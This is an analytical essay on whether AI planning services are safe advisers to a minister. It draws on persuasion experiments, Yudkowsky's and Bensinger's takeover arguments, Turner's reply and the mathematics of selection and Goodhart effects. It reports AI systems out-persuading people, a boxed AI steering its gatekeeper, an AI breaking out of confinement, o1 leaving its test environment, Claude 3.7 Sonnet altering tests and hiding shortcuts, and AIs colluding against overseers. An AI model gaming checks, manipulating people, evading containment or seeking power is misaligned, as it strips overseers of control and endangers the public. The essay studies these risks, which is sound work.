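*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a non-political chat. AI moved people 8.2 points more than ordinary members of the public, 5.9 more than professional canvassers and 4.6 more than elite debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for weeks. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the type of persuader.

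In the fourth experiment, each person could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, AI increased donations by about 21 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for the charity increased them by about 7 pence.

The advantage seems to come from volume. AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over debaters with extra coaching disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and listeners' suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was false. An AI system can also put many claims into a long, dense plan. But the minister has a month and a staff to check them, while these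 participants had a median of 14 minutes and no staff.

The effects also faded, with AI's falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 in a follow-up survey five to ten months later. This is less reassuring for a minister than for a voter, because the minister may have signed the contracts by then.

Covert persuasion had much less effect than open persuasion in a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, the second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question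 about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) likewise finds no evidence that the effects in studies carry over to the real world. Both points are fair for the general public, but they apply less well to the minister. She has asked for advice on this subject and has to read it, so her position is closer to an openly persuasive conversation than to a covert one.

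She could at least ask for documents instead of a chat. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study by Hackenburg's group, found that conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a fixed message, depending on the model. She would lose the chance to ask follow-up questions, though her staff could ask them for her.

She may also want an adviser that can persuade her. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A good adviser should sometimes change her mind by persuasion. Developers can also restrict manipulation directly. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they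 were unsure about with AI systems instructed to argue for or against it. The systems could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and people trusted AI more after it had argued for the conspiracy. But instructing the systems to give only accurate information sharply reduced their power to mislead, and later corrections reversed the increase in belief. Drexler's scoring rule doesn't ban false claims, but it would work well with such a ban.

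## Why would a plan be dangerous before anyone carries it out?

Yudkowsky would worry about a planning service's plans even if the service told no lies and gained nothing from persuading anyone. He took this view years before the tool AI debate, in *Dreams of friendliness* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a reply to people who suggested building a superintelligent oracle. He argued that an oracle would still contain a powerful *optimisation process*, a procedure that searches many possibilities for ones that score well, because it would need one to acquire knowledge, process information efficiently and improve its own code. He added that a superintelligence will find routes to its goals other than those its builders had in mind. The builders of an oracle would therefore face much the same problems as the builders of an agent.

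The best-known form of the argument comes from Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect that AI much smarter than people will kill everyone. MIRI publishes an edited copy. The list is about what people are on course to manage in practice, on the first attempt that matters. Yudkowsky thinks people could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. He would also accept a sufficiently useful system with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. The harm he has in mind is far larger than a dry river or an overpriced grid, so he has more to prove.

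### What people can't foresee

Three items on the list concern whether people can judge a plan by reading it. Item 28 assumes that the AI is smarter than people in whatever field they use it for. The AI searches options that people don't consider, so they can't check every possibility it examined or see every consequence of its output. Item 29 adds that an output has its real effects only after passing through the real world, which is huge and not fully known to people. Yudkowsky concludes that people can't tell whether those effects will be good by inspecting the output.

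The most useful example, in item 36, is of showing people in the thirteenth century the correct design of an air conditioner. They still wouldn't understand why the air comes out cold. A good metalworker of the time might copy every pipe from the drawings. But the machine relies on how fluids take up and give off heat as they evaporate and condense, and nobody then knew the physics, so more honest or more detailed drawings wouldn't have helped.

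These items fit into a longer argument about choosing plans:

1. The proposer searches options that people don't consider, and finds plans they couldn't have found.
2. A plan has its effects in a world that people only partly know.
3. A plan can work through regularities its readers don't know, so a full and accurate description may still leave them unable to predict what it will do.
4. Therefore people can't tell by reading such a plan whether its consequences will be good.
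5. Many of the plans that a powerful search returns would do enormous harm.
6. Therefore a person choosing among those plans may well pick a disastrous one without knowing it.

Items 28, 29 and 36 make a good case that people can't foresee what some plans will do. But the conclusion also depends on premise 5, that the effects will be bad, and these items give no reason to believe it.

People often use things they don't understand without coming to harm. Doctors gave patients aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained how it relieves pain, and they learned what it did by trying it. People in the thirteenth century could have switched on the air conditioner and felt the cold air, if they'd had electricity.

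Yudkowsky argues that some plans cannot be tried out safely first. People can learn a great deal from weaker systems whose failures they survive, but not from an error that kills everyone. His usual example is an AI that emails DNA sequences to firms that turn them into proteins, then bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know what the proteins are for to mix them in a beaker. The mixture forms tiny machines that build better ones, which spread through the atmosphere, hide in people's bloodstreams and strike on a timer. Nobody has built such machines, but the example describes a harm that trials would miss, because each step could look ordinary to the person who takes it and no damage appears until it is too late to respond.

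This answer is weaker for the minister's grid. If the control software in the fifth plan starts failing in one region in year three, the government can see the failures and change course, and Drexler wants plans that allow for this. Premise 5 therefore has to be read more narrowly, as the claim that a powerful search would return many plans whose harm is both enormous and hard to notice early.

The air conditioner example is also weaker in fields that people understand well. Yudkowsky wrote item 36 about human minds, which people understand poorly and which are open to optical illusions, hypnosis and psychosis. He grants that a superintelligence might be unable to beat a person at a game as simple as noughts and crosses. Engineers understand the physics of power lines very well, but they know much less about how voters, markets and large software systems behave. If the fifth plan contains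 the kind of surprise he describes, it is more likely to involve the software or the politics than the wires.

### The person as the AI's arms and legs

Yudkowsky and Soares apply similar reasoning to AI that only gives advice in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the online supplement to their book. They imagine an AI that is allowed to talk to only one person, Alice, whose employers hope to get miraculous new technology through her. To build it, she would almost certainly have to do many things she doesn't fully understand, because people couldn't build the technology on their own. They argue that Alice would then be serving as the AI's arms and legs.

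They add that Alice's case doesn't depend on manipulation. Nobody has to trick her into anything, because following instructions she can't evaluate is the job she accepted. They think a clever AI probably could manipulate even the most paranoid gatekeeper, but they say readers often mistake that claim for their argument.

Alice can refuse any step she doesn't understand, but she would then probably lose the technology that made the AI worth consulting. Yudkowsky thinks this trade-off applies generally, because an AI whose plans people could fully understand would be weaker than people in that field.

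The comparison with limbs is exaggerated in one respect, because Alice, unlike an arm, can stop halfway and ask a chemist what the next step is for. A ministry also employs many people who each understand part of a plan. It could consult AI critics too, although Yudkowsky expects sufficiently capable AI systems to cooperate with one another against the people who have them check each other's work. These checks help only if somebody can recognise a reason to stop.

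### Harm from the plan and harm from the search

A commenter on the 2021 debate between Yudkowsky and his colleagues distinguished two accidents that could happen when people ask an AI to design microscopic robots. The AI might hand over a trap that looks like the design. Or it might do harm while working on the design, for example by breaking out of the computers its operators confined it to.

The commenter saw two defences against a trap. The operators could make sure that the AI is really trying to produce the design they want, which would mean solving the whole alignment problem. Or they could thoroughly understand a design they couldn't have invented, but the commenter doubted that they could be confident they had understood it. Another participant thought a more typical failure was that the AI delivers what people asked for, but they didn't accurately describe what they wanted. This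 can also produce a harmful plan that looks good, even if the AI doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

A breakout is harder to picture, because writing a design doesn't seem to involve acting on the world. The commenter reasoned that a very hard design requires new insights, and that a system can reach them only by working much as an agent does. It has to choose which journal article to reread and which possibility to think through, and it may take on a side task such as learning more about boron chemistry. These choices are harmless while they stay within the system's own reasoning, but seizing more computers would also help it learn boron chemistry. The commenter knew of no way to build a powerful system that would always limit itself to steps like reading the article.

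Only a breakout does harm before anyone carries out the plan, and the minister's choice doesn't protect against it. She could reject all five electricity plans after the damage was done. Drexler relies on bounded tasks for protection, but OpenAI's o1 overstepped its limits on a much easier task when it left its test environment.

Item 8 on Yudkowsky's list suggests why the ability to break out is hard to remove. He argues that the best methods for solving the problems people want solved also work on problems they don't want solved, just as any system able to drive red cars could also drive blue ones. A proposer that can find a way around every obstacle to a new power line can probably also find ways around obstacles to its own work. But a system that is able to break out won't necessarily do so.

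### A plan drawn at random

The most direct argument for premise 5 comes from Rob Bensinger of MIRI, in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). His example is a superhumanly ambitious goal, fast *whole-brain emulation* (running a working copy of a human brain on a computer at high speed). He imagines drawing a plan at random, weighted by length, from all the plans in some formal language that would achieve this goal. Bensinger thinks that pressing a button to carry out this plan would very probably kill everyone. He considers it a misconception that advanced AI is dangerous because of something murky about agents or self-awareness.

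Bensinger says that the danger is "in the task itself", for three reasons. First, doing something so hard usually requires enough knowledge and technology to do many other dangerous things. Second, whatever a plan's goal is, it is more likely to succeed if it includes steps that gather resources and remove threats. Third, people are both a resource and a threat, because their bodies, food, air and sunlight have other uses, and they could build a rival AI with a different plan. He thinks the vast majority of successful plans are deadly, but not all of them.

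He gives no formula, but one standard way to weight by length is to halve a plan's weight for every extra bit of text. The probability of drawing plan *p* is then

P(*p* | success) = 2^(−*ℓ*(*p*)) / Σ 2^(−*ℓ*(*q*))

where *ℓ*(*p*) is the length of *p* in bits and the sum covers every plan *q* that succeeds. If a harmful plan takes 1,000 bits and a safe one takes 1,020, the draw is 2²⁰ times likelier to produce the harmful one, or about a million times. But if there were a million safe plans of that length for each harmful one, the odds would be roughly even. The result therefore depends on how much longer safe plans are and how many of them there are. Nobody has measured either for a task like whole-brain emulation.

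In a dialogue that grew out of the 2021 conversations, two researchers suggested why safe plans might be longer. They were trying to explain Yudkowsky's view that anything good at hard tasks uses goal-directed reasoning, meaning it picks actions for their effects. Such reasoning is a fairly simple and effective way to get things done, so a search for things that work tends to find it. They argued that most plans to cure cancer would fail, and that most that worked would involve gaining resources in ways that are bad for people. Specifying human values takes far more text than specifying the pursuit of power.

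The researchers were discussing only a list of plans, not a machine with goals. They suggested that people who imagine asking an oracle for a hundred plans tend to assume that perhaps half will be reasonable. They thought the difficulty was finding even one good plan to show a reader.

Another participant in that discussion pointed out that a plan for a hard task usually can't list every action in advance. Suppose a biologist plans twenty experiments, each with three possible results, and wants written instructions for every case. There are 3²⁰ possible sequences of results, or about 3.5 billion. The plan can be much shorter if it appoints someone to decide what to do after each experiment. Short plans for hard tasks therefore tend to include a decision maker, which may be another AI. In the minister's fifth plan, the decision maker is the grid-control software. She can read the whole plan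 and still not know what the software will decide in year eight.

This is a better reason for worry than the complexity of human values. A plan can be compatible with people's values without describing them, and a plan for five new substations may leave most of what people care about untouched. That is harder when the plan leaves open-ended decisions to a capable system. Drexler's bounded tasks are meant to limit such delegation, and they would give the minister longer plans with more detail specified in advance.

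One reader objected that the dialogue's reasoning seems to apply to any task. The argument has the same structure if the task is beating a grandmaster at chess instead of curing cancer, but chess programs beat grandmasters without hurting anyone. If the task is taking over the galaxy, the conclusion looks right. The reader asked where between these the danger begins. Someone answered that it depends on how hard the task is and how entangled it is with the rest of the world, since a chess program searches only positions on a board. The reader accepted this but asked why danger should begin at one level of difficulty and not at half or ten times that level. The first AI able to do a valuable piece of science might still be much worse at seizing power than at science.

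That seems to me the strongest objection to applying Bensinger's argument to the minister. Engineers have doubled whole countries' electricity supplies without AI, so some workable plans for this task are of a kind people already understand. Bensinger's argument is about goals that no human plan could reach, and it gives no reason to expect most good electricity plans to be deadly.

### Turner's reply: who draws the plan?

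Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, did his doctorate on where instrumental convergence comes from. Writing in his own name, he answered Bensinger's essay more than two years later in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*. Turner disputes the claim that the danger is a fact about the space of possible plans, independent of the AI's "psychology", but he doesn't argue that advanced AI is safe. By psychology he means anything that affects how the AI works out its next action, including its goals, rules of thumb and search algorithm.

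Bensinger claims that most plans that achieve a hard goal involve dangerous behaviour. Turner first points out that this differs from instrumental convergence, which is about what most goals give an agent reason to do. He calls Bensinger's claim *success-conditioned convergence*. One can be true without the other. If nearly every goal gave an AI a reason to earn some money first, instrumental convergence would hold even if most plans for earning it were harmless.

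Turner's main objection is that we can't predict anything from a claim about "most plans" without knowing how likely an AI is to choose each one. Suppose ten plans would work and nine of them are dangerous. A system that picks among the ten with equal odds will probably pick a dangerous plan, but another system might pick the safe one every time. Bensinger gives shorter plans more weight and throws out the ones that fail. Turner replies that this already assumes something about how an AI generates and selects plans. An AI averse to lying would choose different plans from one that hates people, even for the same task.

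He illustrates the difference with a hallway. A one-way door at one end leads to a room of bananas, a one-way door at the other end leads to a room of apples, and he has only a few minutes. The building prevents him from eating both fruits, whatever he wants, but it doesn't determine which one he eats.

Turner then writes the planner as a function *f* that picks one plan from the set of possible plans. He thinks that people who locate the danger in the task implicitly assume a pure success-seeker:

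*f*(Plans) = the plan *p* with the highest SuccessProbability(*p*)

A second planner follows the same rule but considers only safe plans. Turner stipulates that its safety constraint is correct. Its best plan may be less likely to succeed, and he calls the difference the *alignment tax*:

alignment tax = highest success probability among all plans − highest success probability among safe plans

The available plans and the way the world works determine how much a safer plan lowers the chance of success. Whether the AI accepts that lower chance depends on its psychology.

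He considers two extremes. At the maximum tax, no safe way to succeed exists, so any attempt is dangerous whatever the AI is like. His example is the task of torturing everyone forever, and he notes that Bensinger doesn't claim that useful tasks are like this. At zero tax, safe plans are easy to find, and any danger comes only from how the AI picks a plan. Real tasks fall between these extremes, and there the AI's psychology determines whether it gives up some success for safety, whether it is willing to lie, and which kinds of plan it considers next.

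Turner compares Google's Gemini 3 Pro with "MechaHitler", a persona that xAI's chatbot Grok adopted in 2025. An honest system with an imperfect safety filter might reject a dangerous plan that is likely to succeed and keep looking for a safe one. He thinks MechaHitler would be less likely to do that.

### Counting plans and comparing the best ones

Turner's formula describes a different planner from the one in Bensinger's thought experiment. Bensinger's planner picks at random from the successful plans, while Turner's always picks the plan most likely to succeed. The two can give opposite results.

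Suppose 1,000 plans could double the electricity supply and 900 of them would do grave harm. Picking one uniformly at random gives a harmful plan 90 per cent of the time. If the best harmful plan has a 95 per cent chance of success and the best safe plan 90 per cent, the success-seeker picks the harmful one, and the alignment tax is 5 percentage points. But if the best safe plan has a 96 per cent chance, the success-seeker picks that one and the tax is zero, although 900 of the 1,000 plans are still harmful. Showing that most successful plans are dangerous therefore doesn't show that the alignment tax is high.

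The formula for the tax also leaves out the time spent searching. If one plan in ten is safe, drawing plans at random, each equally likely, takes ten tries on average to find a safe one. If one in a million is safe, it takes a million tries, and a company in a hurry may stop long before that. Turner seems to have this in mind when he describes zero tax as a case where safe plans are easy to find, but his formula compares only chances of success. If searching takes time, the proportion of dangerous plans matters again, which makes Bensinger's argument somewhat stronger.

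### When "most" is a good explanation

The best objection to Turner came from a commenter under the essay, who compared the plans to gas in two equal containers joined by an open sliding door. If someone closes the door, neither side will end up with more than 55 per cent of the particles, because very few arrangements are that lopsided. With 100 particles, the chance that a given side has more than 55 per cent is about 14 per cent. With 10,000 it is less than 1 in 10²³, and a real container holds vastly more. Someone with the right equipment could in principle track the particles and move the door to let them through in only one direction. But counting the arrangements is still a good first explanation of why an ordinary person will fail to get such an uneven split.

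The commenter thought "most programs that would create such a brain-copying device also kill everyone" might be an equally good first explanation of why AI goes wrong. In the commenter's view, it would not be enough to reply that another way of picking programs is possible in principle. Turner answered that people still shouldn't blame the programs themselves while ignoring how anyone picks among them, and that the importance of psychology varies with the task and its alignment tax. The commenter accepted that the question was open and said that no one in the discussion had yet given a good argument either way.

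Counting works for the gas because the way people normally close a door is unrelated to where the particles are. But an AI company trains on human writing and penalises some harmful answers, so the way it picks plans, or the systems that make them, is related to harm. The analogy holds only if this connection is too weak to matter for very hard tasks, or if training breaks it. Whether either is true depends on how AI systems come to choose what they choose, which is the question Turner wanted his opponents to address.

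But his definition makes the general point almost too easy to prove. Another commenter observed that "psychology" in his sense amounts to a probability distribution over everything the system might do. It could include an absolute rule, backed by perfect knowledge, that the system never does anything unsafe. Such a rule would of course change the outcome, but it is much less clear whether anyone can build a system that follows one.

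### What kind of planner does training produce?

Bensinger had already argued that machine learning is on course to produce things closer to randomly sampled plans than to the plans of "a civilization of human von Neumanns", a reference to the mathematician John von Neumann. He says in a footnote that neither is a particularly good approximation. He thinks people feel safe with plans because the plans they know are weak or come from humans, who share many values and ways of thinking.

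Some critics replied that language models learn from human writing and so pick up human habits of thought. Another reader pointed out that users can ask a system how a person would do something, and then follow that plan. Asking how a careful engineer would double the electricity supply allows far fewer plans than asking for any plan that would double it. Bensinger had anticipated part of this, writing that a system doesn't need to be human to predict humans, any more than it has to be a cloud to model clouds. He wasn't sure that systems like GPT could ever reach a goal as hard as whole-brain emulation, but he expected that any that did would be alien inside. The critics' point is more convincing for goals like electricity, where human plans already work, than for goals no human has reached.

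Yudkowsky also makes claims about what training produces. Evolution selected people strictly for leaving descendants, yet they invented contraception. He concludes that training corrects false beliefs, because they lead to wrong predictions, but that a system with the wrong goal may pass every test during training and go wrong only in new situations. These are claims about psychology in Turner's sense, so Turner's reply doesn't address them, though it does rule out reaching the same conclusion just by counting plans.

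A small example shows what can happen when training mainly rewards success. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected values directly or changing the tests, instead of solving the problem. Some users reported that it hid these shortcuts in other files. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* cites the case as evidence that developers can't get docile tools just by wanting them, since training rewarded whatever cheating the model could get away with. Turner could cite it too, because the cheating came from what training rewarded and how the model learned from it, and writing a program didn't require cheating. On either reading, cheating on a programming test is far less serious than producing a plan that kills everyone.

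Turner accepts as a valid conjecture the weaker claim that systems optimised hard for success may by default come to select dangerous plans, largely because unsafe plans are so common. Much of Bensinger's worry still applies if this is true, but developers can respond by rewarding other things besides success and by making a system keep searching when its best plan is harmful.

Turner's own theorems give a reason not to rely only on avoiding extreme optimisation. He explains that, for suitable sets of goals, they predict power-seeking in planners that always choose the best available option and in some that settle for one that is good enough. A proposer told to stop at an adequate electricity plan might still favour plans that gain more control than the task needs.

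For the minister, how a service picks its plans matters mainly as evidence of what those plans would do. Identical plans carried out in the same circumstances will have the same effects, whichever service wrote them. But if she can't foresee those effects by reading a plan, she may learn more from finding out what the service's developers rewarded and which kinds of plan it discards before she sees any. Drexler considers it more important to understand the proposals themselves. If Yudkowsky is right about how little people can learn from reading a plan, and Turner is right about where the danger comes from, it may be more important to understand how the service picks its plans when those plans are the most ambitious ones.

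## How far can a choice among a few options steer the outcome?

If the minister's five plans came from a search through millions of candidates, the planning service rejected far more plans than she ever will. Choosing among so few options does little to find a good plan, but it can do a lot to avoid a bad one if the person choosing can recognise harm.

### How much narrowing a choice can do

*Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) proposes a measure of how strongly a process steers an outcome. It starts with the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good, by the process's own preferences, as the one it achieved. The process's power in bits is the base-2 logarithm of one over that fraction. Hitting a target that covers one outcome in eight takes 3 bits, and one in a million takes about 20. Yudkowsky applies the same idea to plans.

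A choice among *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits, since that is enough to identify the chosen option. This gives 3 bits for eight plans and about 2.3 for the minister's five. Suppose only one candidate plan in 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, is workable. A service that gives the minister eight workable plans has narrowed the candidates by 40 bits, and her choice adds at most 3.

The figure of 40 depends heavily on what counts as a candidate. It might be reasonable if the candidates include every document that reads like a plan. If they include only plans that a competent engineer would write, perhaps one in ten is workable, and the service contributes little more than 3 bits. Yudkowsky grants that nobody can calculate exact figures for most real problems. The minister's request also narrows the field, because each requirement that excludes half of the remaining plans adds a bit. Ten such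 requirements cut the field by a factor of about a thousand, though she can only require things she has thought of.

The number of bits also doesn't measure what is at stake. In Yudkowsky's essay, a single switch decides whether the world is saved or destroyed, and setting it correctly takes one bit. In the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, a reader imagined an AI whose goal is to keep a coin from landing heads. It vaporises the coin and builds a structure around a star to keep checking that the coin is gone, yet by this measure it has applied less than one bit.

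A veto is also a choice between two options, so it carries at most one bit, yet it can avert a disaster. If a tenth of all plans are harmful, excluding them all takes only log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits. The minister could use all 2.3 bits to choose the cheapest plan and be no safer.

### Adding and removing

Suppose the service draws eight plans independently. Whatever rule the minister uses to choose among them, she can't make any kind of plan more than eight times as likely as it was in a single draw. If only one plan in a million is safe, the chance that she sees a safe one is at most eight in a million. But she can make a kind of plan less likely by much more than a factor of eight. If half the plans are harmful and she can always tell which, she ends up with a harmful one only when all eight are harmful, a 1 in 256 chance. If she can also reject all eight, she never ends up with a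 harmful plan.

AI developers use a similar procedure called *best-of-n*, in which a system draws *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Researchers measure its effect by the *KL divergence*, which here is the average logarithm of how many times likelier the selection made the answers it picked. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*, worth about 1.44 bits. The formula for best-of-*n* is

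log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

To derive it, let *u* be an answer's rank, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw is equally likely to have any rank, while the winner, the best of *n* draws, has rank *u* with density *n u*^(*n*−1). The divergence is the average of log(*n u*^(*n*−1)) over winners. Since log *u* averages −1/*n* over winners, this gives the formula. The divergence is 0.81 nats (1.2 bits) for five plans and 1.20 nats (1.7 bits) for eight. These figures are below log₂ *n* because an answer of middling rank sometimes wins.

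Many papers treated this formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound, though it is nearly exact when the draws rarely repeat. Their counterexample is a system with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. With *n* draws, the chance of ending with the bad output is 1 in 2ⁿ, but the divergence never exceeds log 2, or one bit, however large *n* is. So by this measure, even the best possible screen against a harm that affects half of all plans counts as very little selection.

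### Screening out harmful plans

What matters for safety, then, is whether the minister's choices track harm. Let *b* be the share of plans that are harmful, *t* the rate at which she accepts good plans, and *f* her *false approval rate*, the share of harmful plans that she accepts anyway. Out of all plans, she approves a fraction *bf* that are harmful and a fraction (1 − *b*)*t* that are good. The harmful share of the plans she approves is therefore

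*bf* / (*bf* + (1 − *b*)*t*)

As an illustration, suppose she reviews 1,000 plans, of which 100 are harmful, and accepts 90 per cent of the good ones.

| False approval rate | Harmful plans approved | All plans approved | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 820 | 1.2% |
| 80% | 80 | 890 | 9.0% |
| 90% | 90 | 900 | 10% |
| 100% | 100 | 910 | 11% |

If the reviewer accepts 10 per cent of harmful plans, her review removes most of the danger. At 80 per cent, it removes hardly any, even though she rejects one harmful plan in five. At 90 per cent, she accepts harmful and good plans equally often, so the review gives no protection. Above 90 per cent, the review increases the danger. This could happen if harmful plans tend to look better than good ones, for instance because they leave out a safeguard and so cost less.

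The formula is simpler in terms of odds. The odds that an approved plan is harmful are the original odds, *b*/(1 − *b*), multiplied by *f*/*t*. If the minister accepts half as many plans of both kinds, *f*/*t* stays the same, so each approved plan is as risky as before. To lower that risk, she has to get better at telling the two kinds apart.

The original share of harmful plans matters just as much, and Drexler and Yudkowsky would estimate it very differently. Suppose 99 per cent of the plans are harmful, as Bensinger's argument might suggest for a task like whole-brain emulation. If the judge who cut the risk from 10 per cent to 1.2 per cent reviewed these plans, 92 per cent of those she approved would be harmful. To cut that share to 1 per cent and still accept 90 per cent of good plans, she could wrongly accept only about one harmful plan in 11,000. A review that is adequate for ordinary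 electricity plans could therefore be useless for the most ambitious plans, even if the reviewers were equally good at judging both. They would probably be worse at judging the ambitious plans, and experiments on weaker judges with stronger advisers have begun to measure how much worse.

### Many decisions and shared flaws

Even a risk of 1.2 per cent per decision adds up over many decisions. If a government makes *k* independent decisions, each with risk *r*, the chance that at least one goes wrong is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*k*. For 100 decisions at 1.2 per cent, that is about 70 per cent. To keep the total risk below 1 per cent in the same illustration, the minister could accept at most about one harmful plan in 1,200.

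Whether 70 per cent is alarming depends on how bad the harm is. A government that makes 100 large decisions and ends up with one or two overpriced power stations is doing well, and it can learn from the mistakes. Drexler's provision for revising plans helps with mistakes like these, but it does nothing if a plan causes harm that nobody recovers from, because no one could then correct the mistake.

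The calculation also assumes that the mistakes are independent. If they all came from one blind spot that spoiled either every decision or none, the chance of any harm would be only 1.2 per cent, but if harm did occur, all 100 decisions would go wrong. The average number of harmful plans is the same either way. A country should therefore prefer independent mistakes if it can survive a few bad plans, but the blind spot if it can't survive even one.

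Correlation matters more for the plans on a single menu. If each of the minister's five plans has a 10 per cent chance of being harmful and these chances are independent, the probability that all five are harmful is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. If the plans instead share one possible flaw, such as an error in the simulation the service used for all of them, that probability is 0.1, which is 10,000 times as high.

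Even a small chance of a shared flaw can account for most of the risk that every plan is harmful. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a flaw that makes every plan harmful, and otherwise each plan has an independent 9.1 per cent chance of harm. Each plan is still harmful about 10 per cent of the time. But the chance that all five are harmful is about 1 per cent, roughly 1,000 times higher than with full independence, and requesting fifty plans instead of five would barely reduce it. This is a good reason to prefer separate services, as Drexler does, provided that they really differ in their data and methods.

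However, variety helps only a minister who can recognise harm. If she can't, and picks by price or at random, her risk of choosing a harmful plan is 10 per cent whether the five plans have independent flaws or identical ones (and higher if harm makes a plan cheaper). If she can recognise harm but the plans share a flaw, her only protection is to reject them all. Her right to do so therefore matters most when the plans don't really differ, and a government that has promised to pick one of the five has given up that right.

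### The optimiser's curse

Someone who can't recognise harm directly may rely on estimates of each plan's value. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the option with the highest estimate will, on average, turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. That option usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because its value was overestimated.

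Suppose five electricity plans are all worth the same, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of €20 billion. The highest of five such errors averages 1.16 standard deviations, so the winning plan will look about €23 billion better than it is. With thirty plans, the gap grows to about €41 billion. Similarly, the plan that looks safest is likely to be one whose risk the analysts underestimated. In 2007, Smith and Winkler corrected some of their numbers but kept their finding that the gap between the chosen option's estimated and true value shrinks as the options' true values lie further apart. The gap should therefore be smaller with five very different plans than with five near-copies, as long as some are clearly better than others.

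Their remedy is to move each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, with less reliable estimates moving further. Suppose the true values of energy plans vary around an average with a standard deviation of €20 billion. The fifth plan, with its new control software, looks €60 billion better than average, but the error on that estimate has a standard deviation of €40 billion. The reactor plan looks €40 billion better than average, and its error has a standard deviation of €10 billion. The correction multiplies each advantage by *s*²/(*s*² + *e*²), where *s* is the standard deviation of the true values and *e* is that of the error. The fifth plan's advantage shrinks to €12 billion and the reactor plan's to €32 billion, so the ranking reverses.

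The winner's curse is already large where AI systems choose among their own proposals. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026), language models rewrote their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, and the system kept the best one if it beat the current version on a set of test questions. The final score exceeded the accuracy on 600 separate questions by 13 to 20 percentage points when the test set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. After the first rewrite, only 4 to 39 per cent of new versions were real improvements, depending on the setting.

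The four versions in each round also shared part of their error, because they were tested on the same questions against the same rival. A shared error can't change which of the four wins, but it can make all four look better than the version they would replace. Similarly, a service that overrates all five plans equally doesn't change which one the minister prefers, but it does distort her decision about whether to accept any of them.

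Hu and Tang also give a rule for how large a measured improvement should be before anyone accepts it. If the errors are independent, the threshold is

−*μ* × *e*²/*s*²

where *μ* is the average true effect of a proposal, *e*² is the variance of the measurement error and *s*² is the variance of the true effects. If the average proposal makes things 2 points worse, and the error variance is three times the variance of the true effects, a proposal should beat the status quo by more than 6 points. A minister who thinks most ambitious plans are harmful should by the same logic demand a large apparent advantage. But the corrected rules that Hu and Tang tried did no better over whole runs than keeping whatever scored higher, so she shouldn't expect too much from such a rule.

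### When harder selection lowers true value

The optimiser's curse makes people expect too much from the winner, but the winner may still be the best available choice. A more serious problem arises when searching through more plans makes the winner itself worse. Let a plan's score be *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is its true value and *X* is the judge's error. Selecting harder means requiring a higher *U*.

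Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, found that the result depends on how common extreme errors are. An error is *heavy-tailed* if its extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve. Wealth has heavy tails, for example, while height has light ones. If the error is independent of true value and its tails are light enough, the average true value of the selected plans keeps rising as the required score rises, provided true value has no upper limit. If the error has much heavier tails than true value, an extremely high score almost always comes from a huge error, and their average true value falls back to that of a plan picked at random.

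So independent errors can remove all the benefit of selection, but in the limit they leave the minister no worse off than if she had picked at random. She does worse than that only if the errors are linked to harm. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is a trap that would do grave damage but gets the highest possible score, and the judge scores all other plans correctly. If the service draws five plans and keeps the one with the highest score, it keeps a trap 0.05 per cent of the time. If it draws 10,000, the figure is 63 per cent, and if it draws 100,000, it is over 99.99 per cent.

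Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied mathematically how links between true value and error affect selection. If both follow normal distributions and true value varies more than error, harder selection still raises true value, even when the two are related. They also built an example in which the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest for the worst options, and harder selection drives true value down to its minimum. Yudkowsky's warnings about powerful search resemble this second example, since he expects the most impressive plans to include some that impress people because of something those people fail to see.

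Experiments can partly settle which case applies to real judges. Kwa and colleagues examined two *reward models*, AI systems that score answers in place of people, and found the scores mostly consistent with light tails. That would be reassuring if the errors were independent of quality, but they think the two are probably related. Such a relationship would explain why Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in the earlier experiments of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that true quality fell under strong selection.

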